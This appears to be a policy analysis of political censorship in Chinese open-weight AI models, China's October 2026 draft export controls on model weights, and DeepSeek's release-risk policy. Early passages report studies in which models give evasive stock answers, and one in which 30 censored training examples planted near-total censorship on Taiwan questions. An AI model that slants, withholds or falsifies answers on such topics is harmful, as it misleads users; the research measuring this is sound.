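R1-1776 may be less accurate than the original R1 on the suppressed topics. For 600 prompts, Naseh and colleagues compared R1-1776's answers with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. Of the two AI judges they used, o3 rated the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.17%. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The AI judges could be wrong, but this example shows that a model that no longer refuses can still give users false information.

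New models trained on a censored model's outputs don't necessarily inherit the censorship. CTGT trained a model on V4 Flash's outputs, and it answered the question about Uyghur detention that V4 Flash had evaded. The six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs answered nearly all the questions that R1 censored. But Naseh and colleagues found that censorship transfers easily if the training data contains it. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, and the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell.

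### Whether censored weights imply a binding rule

Regulation probably contributes to the censorship in DeepSeek's model, but this doesn't prove that the law covers the weights. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain by weaker technology or different customers. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused only 10% of questions in Chinese, compared with 32% to 60% for the three later Chinese models. Pan and Xu caution that none of this establishes causation, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness.

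But even if regulation caused the censorship, the rule responsible doesn't necessarily cover publishing weights. Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval for all Chinese models before release. That is too broad, because Article 17, which they also cite, covers only certain services to the public. The law can still affect published weights, because the filing tests give DeepSeek a reason to train approved answers into its chatbot's model, and it can then publish the same weights.

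DeepSeek's six small models fit this explanation better than the view that the law required DeepSeek to censor R1's published weights. They showed R1's kind of censorship on at most 0.30% of the prompts. If Chinese law required published weights to follow the official line, DeepSeek would apparently have broken it with all six. But the authorities might have overlooked or tolerated this, and a model can slant its answers without using R1's stock phrases.

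Alibaba's QwQ-32B is also evidence against a general duty to censor weights, but it complicates the explanation that weights are censored because the hosted service reuses them. Its weights clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, while Naseh and colleagues found the same model much stricter on Alibaba's own website. So Alibaba could rely mostly on a filter, at least until November 2025, when the current security standard, which sets a pass mark for the model's direct output, took effect. DeepSeek may have had the same option with R1 but chosen to train the model more strictly.

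Demand within China is another possible motive, since other companies can more easily use a filed model in public products. A developer thinking mainly of Chinese customers would care most about answers in Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking fits that pattern, but R1 fits it less well because it also censors heavily in English. The legal duty on DeepSeek's chatbot also concerns users in China, so a difference between languages cannot show whether the motive is legal or commercial.

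Some of the censorship could also come from training data that nobody chose for political reasons. Chinese websites have removed sensitive material for decades, and a model trained on what remains may absorb the official view. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English and Chinese. Answers differed much less between the languages than between Chinese and foreign models, so training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. R1's tendency to skip its reasoning and give a stock answer also looks more like the result of deliberate training than of a gap in its knowledge.

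Companies can also restrict answers when no law requires them to. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that Meta's chatbot was unusually evasive on questions about Meta, while the open version of the same Llama 4 model was not.

A more informative case would be a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights but has never run a public service in China. If its models were as censored as R1, the reason could not be that it had released a model built for its own public chatbot there, but it could still be that it wanted to attract Chinese customers.

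## Rules on releasing weights, and why Beijing allows it

Since October 2026 China has had a rule in its export law that appears to cover publishing model weights. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology have proposed export controls on the most capable AI models, and they treat open-sourcing a model as a form of export. The proposal would make such releases easy to license. DeepSeek's own policy, published in December, sets stricter conditions for releasing its strongest models.

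### The draft list and the registration duty

The Ministry of Commerce published the proposal on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). The two ministries want to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones. The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

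The public could comment until 15 November. It is unconfirmed whether the ministries have since adopted a final list. Until they do, the draft does not require anyone to get a licence.

The announcement also immediately required exporters to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the draft list. This requirement runs from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports already under way. The registration form asks for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The announcement does not mention waiting for approval.

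An exporter must register in these cases:

- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- it licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity;
- the ministry requires registration by notice.

None of these cases mentions uploading a file. An open licence fits the second case best, because the MIT License on DeepSeek's models lets people abroad use them. The form suits a public download less well, since a download has no single recipient or destination and usually no price. In a Q&A published with the announcement, the ministry's spokesperson said exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered.

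### Which models the draft would restrict

The thresholds for large models come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists them as:

- more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) in training;
- more than 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights;
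- capability among the top ten models in the world.

Stan joins these criteria with "or", so a model would apparently have to meet only one of them. A developer knows a model's size and can calculate the computing power used to train it, but cannot be sure of its rank, which depends on competitors and on the tests officials choose. A small model could be restricted because it performs unusually well, then drop out of the top ten when others overtake it.

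According to the post, the draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size. Both terms are legal categories for data the state considers sensitive. The draft would also restrict AI agents above a set performance level, and prohibit exports of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

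Two other entries could affect general-purpose models. The draft prohibits exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. A strong coding model may be able to do both even if it wasn't built for either. If the first entry covered every such model, it could stop the release of China's best open models, which would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's stated support for open source. The entries more plausibly cover only tools built for those purposes, but neither the announcement nor the Q&A makes this clear.

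### How the draft treats open-sourcing

The ministry's spokesperson said in the Q&A that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing and similar measures, so companies could basically export as soon as they reported. The same would apply to some other activities, such as joint research abroad and Chinese companies running their own computing centres overseas. This presumably helps only with restricted technologies, since prohibited ones cannot be licensed.

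The draft also does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Models such as R1 and V4, which DeepSeek published before October, should therefore be outside the controls.

This exclusion does not cover the first release of a new model, because the model is not public until then. If the draft became final, DeepSeek would need a licence to upload a new model with 3 trillion parameters, although it should get one almost automatically. Once the weights were public, a Chinese contractor could install them for a customer in Brazil without a licence. The first upload would be the government's main chance to intervene, and it could not recall the files afterwards.

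### Exports and domestic services

The Interim Measures cover services to the public in mainland China, while the export draft would apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. The ministry does not regard a foreign customer's use of DeepSeek's API as an export of the model, because the customer receives only answers and the weights stay on DeepSeek's servers.

The table shows how the two sets of rules would apply to a model that meets one of the draft's thresholds for restriction:

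| Activity | Interim Measures | Export draft |
|---|---|---|
| Running a public chatbot in mainland China | Apply | Does not apply |
| Offering an app or API only to customers abroad | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Publishing the weights for the first time | Probably do not apply | Applies, with a near-automatic licence |
| Sharing weights that are already public | Probably do not apply | Does not apply |
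| Installing an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers for its own use | Do not apply | Applies |
| Placing an unpublished model on the company's own cloud abroad | Apply only if it serves the public in mainland China | Applies, possibly with a near-automatic licence |

The spokesperson also excluded "lightweight" deployment on local devices. This is harder to explain than the exclusion for APIs, because a model that runs on a device has to be copied to it. The ministry may regard such models as too weak to matter, but the Q&A gives no reason.

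The spokesperson justified the AI controls by citing the risks of attacks on critical infrastructure and of losing control of AI. The Q&A contains no requirement that exported models give politically approved answers. These rules therefore do not explain the censorship in R1's weights, which DeepSeek published long before the announcement.

### The first registrations

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed export registration, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian on 22 October. In Stan's translation, they "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests that the ministry granted permission. But the announcement requires only registration, and the Chinese wording in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) is closer to saying that they registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing.

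The claim rests on a state-affiliated account. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters's request for comment, according to Stan, and 第一财经 does not name the models. If the post is accurate, DeepSeek treated at least one open release as an export it had to register, and the procedure took less than a week.

### DeepSeek's policy on its own releases

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the policy as internal. It is not a regulation, and DeepSeek can change it.

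The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It does not list politically sensitive answers as a separate risk. For each risk, DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do so, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

DeepSeek assesses the hosted service and the weights separately because downloaded weights do not include the service's filters. Yicai's Chinese report says that every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas without those filters. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) instead lists this testing as a condition for the middle of three risk levels. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) supports Yicai's broader version.

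The levels depend on how a model compares with other companies' models as well as DeepSeek's own:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
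| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines |

DeepSeek assigns a separate level to each risk area. If a model were at L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks, the L3 rating would presumably be enough to hold back the weights. DeepSeek might still offer that model through its website, with filters. Its strongest models could therefore remain available only as a service.

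Because the levels are relative, a DeepSeek model at L2 could fall to L1 if a competitor publishes a stronger open model, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. This makes some sense, because releasing a model adds less risk if people can already download a better one. But if several companies reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. The red lines are supposed to limit this, but how well they do so depends largely on how DeepSeek measures a model's distance from them.

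The company has set up an AI ethics committee of at least seven members to supervise the policy. They come from management and from teams including safety, legal affairs and product development, and the committee can invite outside experts. So the people who approve a release mostly work for the company that wants to make it. Yicai cautions that it is unclear whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

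Outsiders will be able to check some of the assessment, because the policy requires a model card, a public description of the model, with every release. According to 程, the card must confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, summarise the results and explain the decision to publish.

DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to independently assess a version of V4 Pro. Concordia published its assessment on 25 November. 程 mentions it but does not give the results, so 程's account does not show how much the service-level filters reduce the risks.

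### Why Beijing tolerates open releases

One explanation is that the government controls the internet in China well enough to tolerate downloadable models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models. Reaching many people in China means using platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts. The most capable models can also need hardware costing millions of dollars, and Webster notes that training has built some political discipline into the weights.

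The first part of this argument is the strongest, since small models are cheap to run and DeepSeek's six showed almost none of R1's censorship. If the authorities knowingly tolerated the release of those six, they may care more about how people distribute a model's output than whether every copy is censored.

The government also gains from open releases. Cheung and Wang describe them as a response to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of US computing capacity. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Government bodies, banks and the military can run the models offline on sensitive data, without depending on a provider that could cut off their access.

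Cheung and Wang also see open models as a way to gain influence in developing countries. The October proposal supports this view. The ministry's spokesperson promised extra help with technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries joined as founding members in July.

Beijing's tolerance only partly explains open releases, because companies also have their own reasons to publish. A product director at the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's success with R1 had changed the minds of Zhipu's leaders about open models. The director added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu could only reach them with open models. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld some of its strongest models.

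### Whether the tolerance will last

*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a shift to tighter rules might be imminent. That month, Reuters reported that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft was milder than those talks suggested, since it does not cover access through apps and APIs and promises easy licences for open-sourcing.

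Webster argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance development and security. Xi Jinping had encouraged open source in a July speech but had also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thought the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could eventually lead to restrictions. The October draft's entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities support that prediction. The ministries have since made the balance somewhat clearer by proposing a default in favour of release, but they have not finalised it.

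Cheung and Wang expected a system of tiers, with free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. The draft has a similar structure. Most AI technology stays free to export, some needs a licence and some may not leave the country. But the licence is nearly automatic, so it is much weaker than the security review they expected for frontier models, and so far it restricts open releases very little.

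Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is letting models leave the country while making clear that it can stop them. This fits the October documents well, since a licence that is automatic today can become discretionary, and the ministry can already extend registration to other cases by notice. As Webster points out, the government could probably have stopped a release before October too. It now has a standard procedure and advance notice of exports.

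The ministry's spokesperson, however, called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Experts quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, said it would keep core technology in China without impeding international exchange. These statements are consistent with the easy licence for open-sourcing, but routine catalogue updates do not usually require companies to register exports before the new list is final.

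### Proposals from Chinese scholars

Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Chen would require only a regulatory filing for basic open-source technology, but export controls and a security assessment for frontier technology. In principle, developers would not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

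Huang Li has proposed a negative list of models whose weights developers would be barred from publishing. It would include models that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, and models that could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The list would be stricter than DeepSeek's policy, which allows the company to release even a frontier model if it finds a sufficient safety margin. It could be hard to apply, because finding vulnerabilities is a normal part of defending software and many good coding models can do it.

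Other scholars have proposed treating open source more leniently in some respects. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who also supports tiered regulation, led the drafting of the scholars' model law that contains the liability clause for open-source AI. None of these proposals has legal force.
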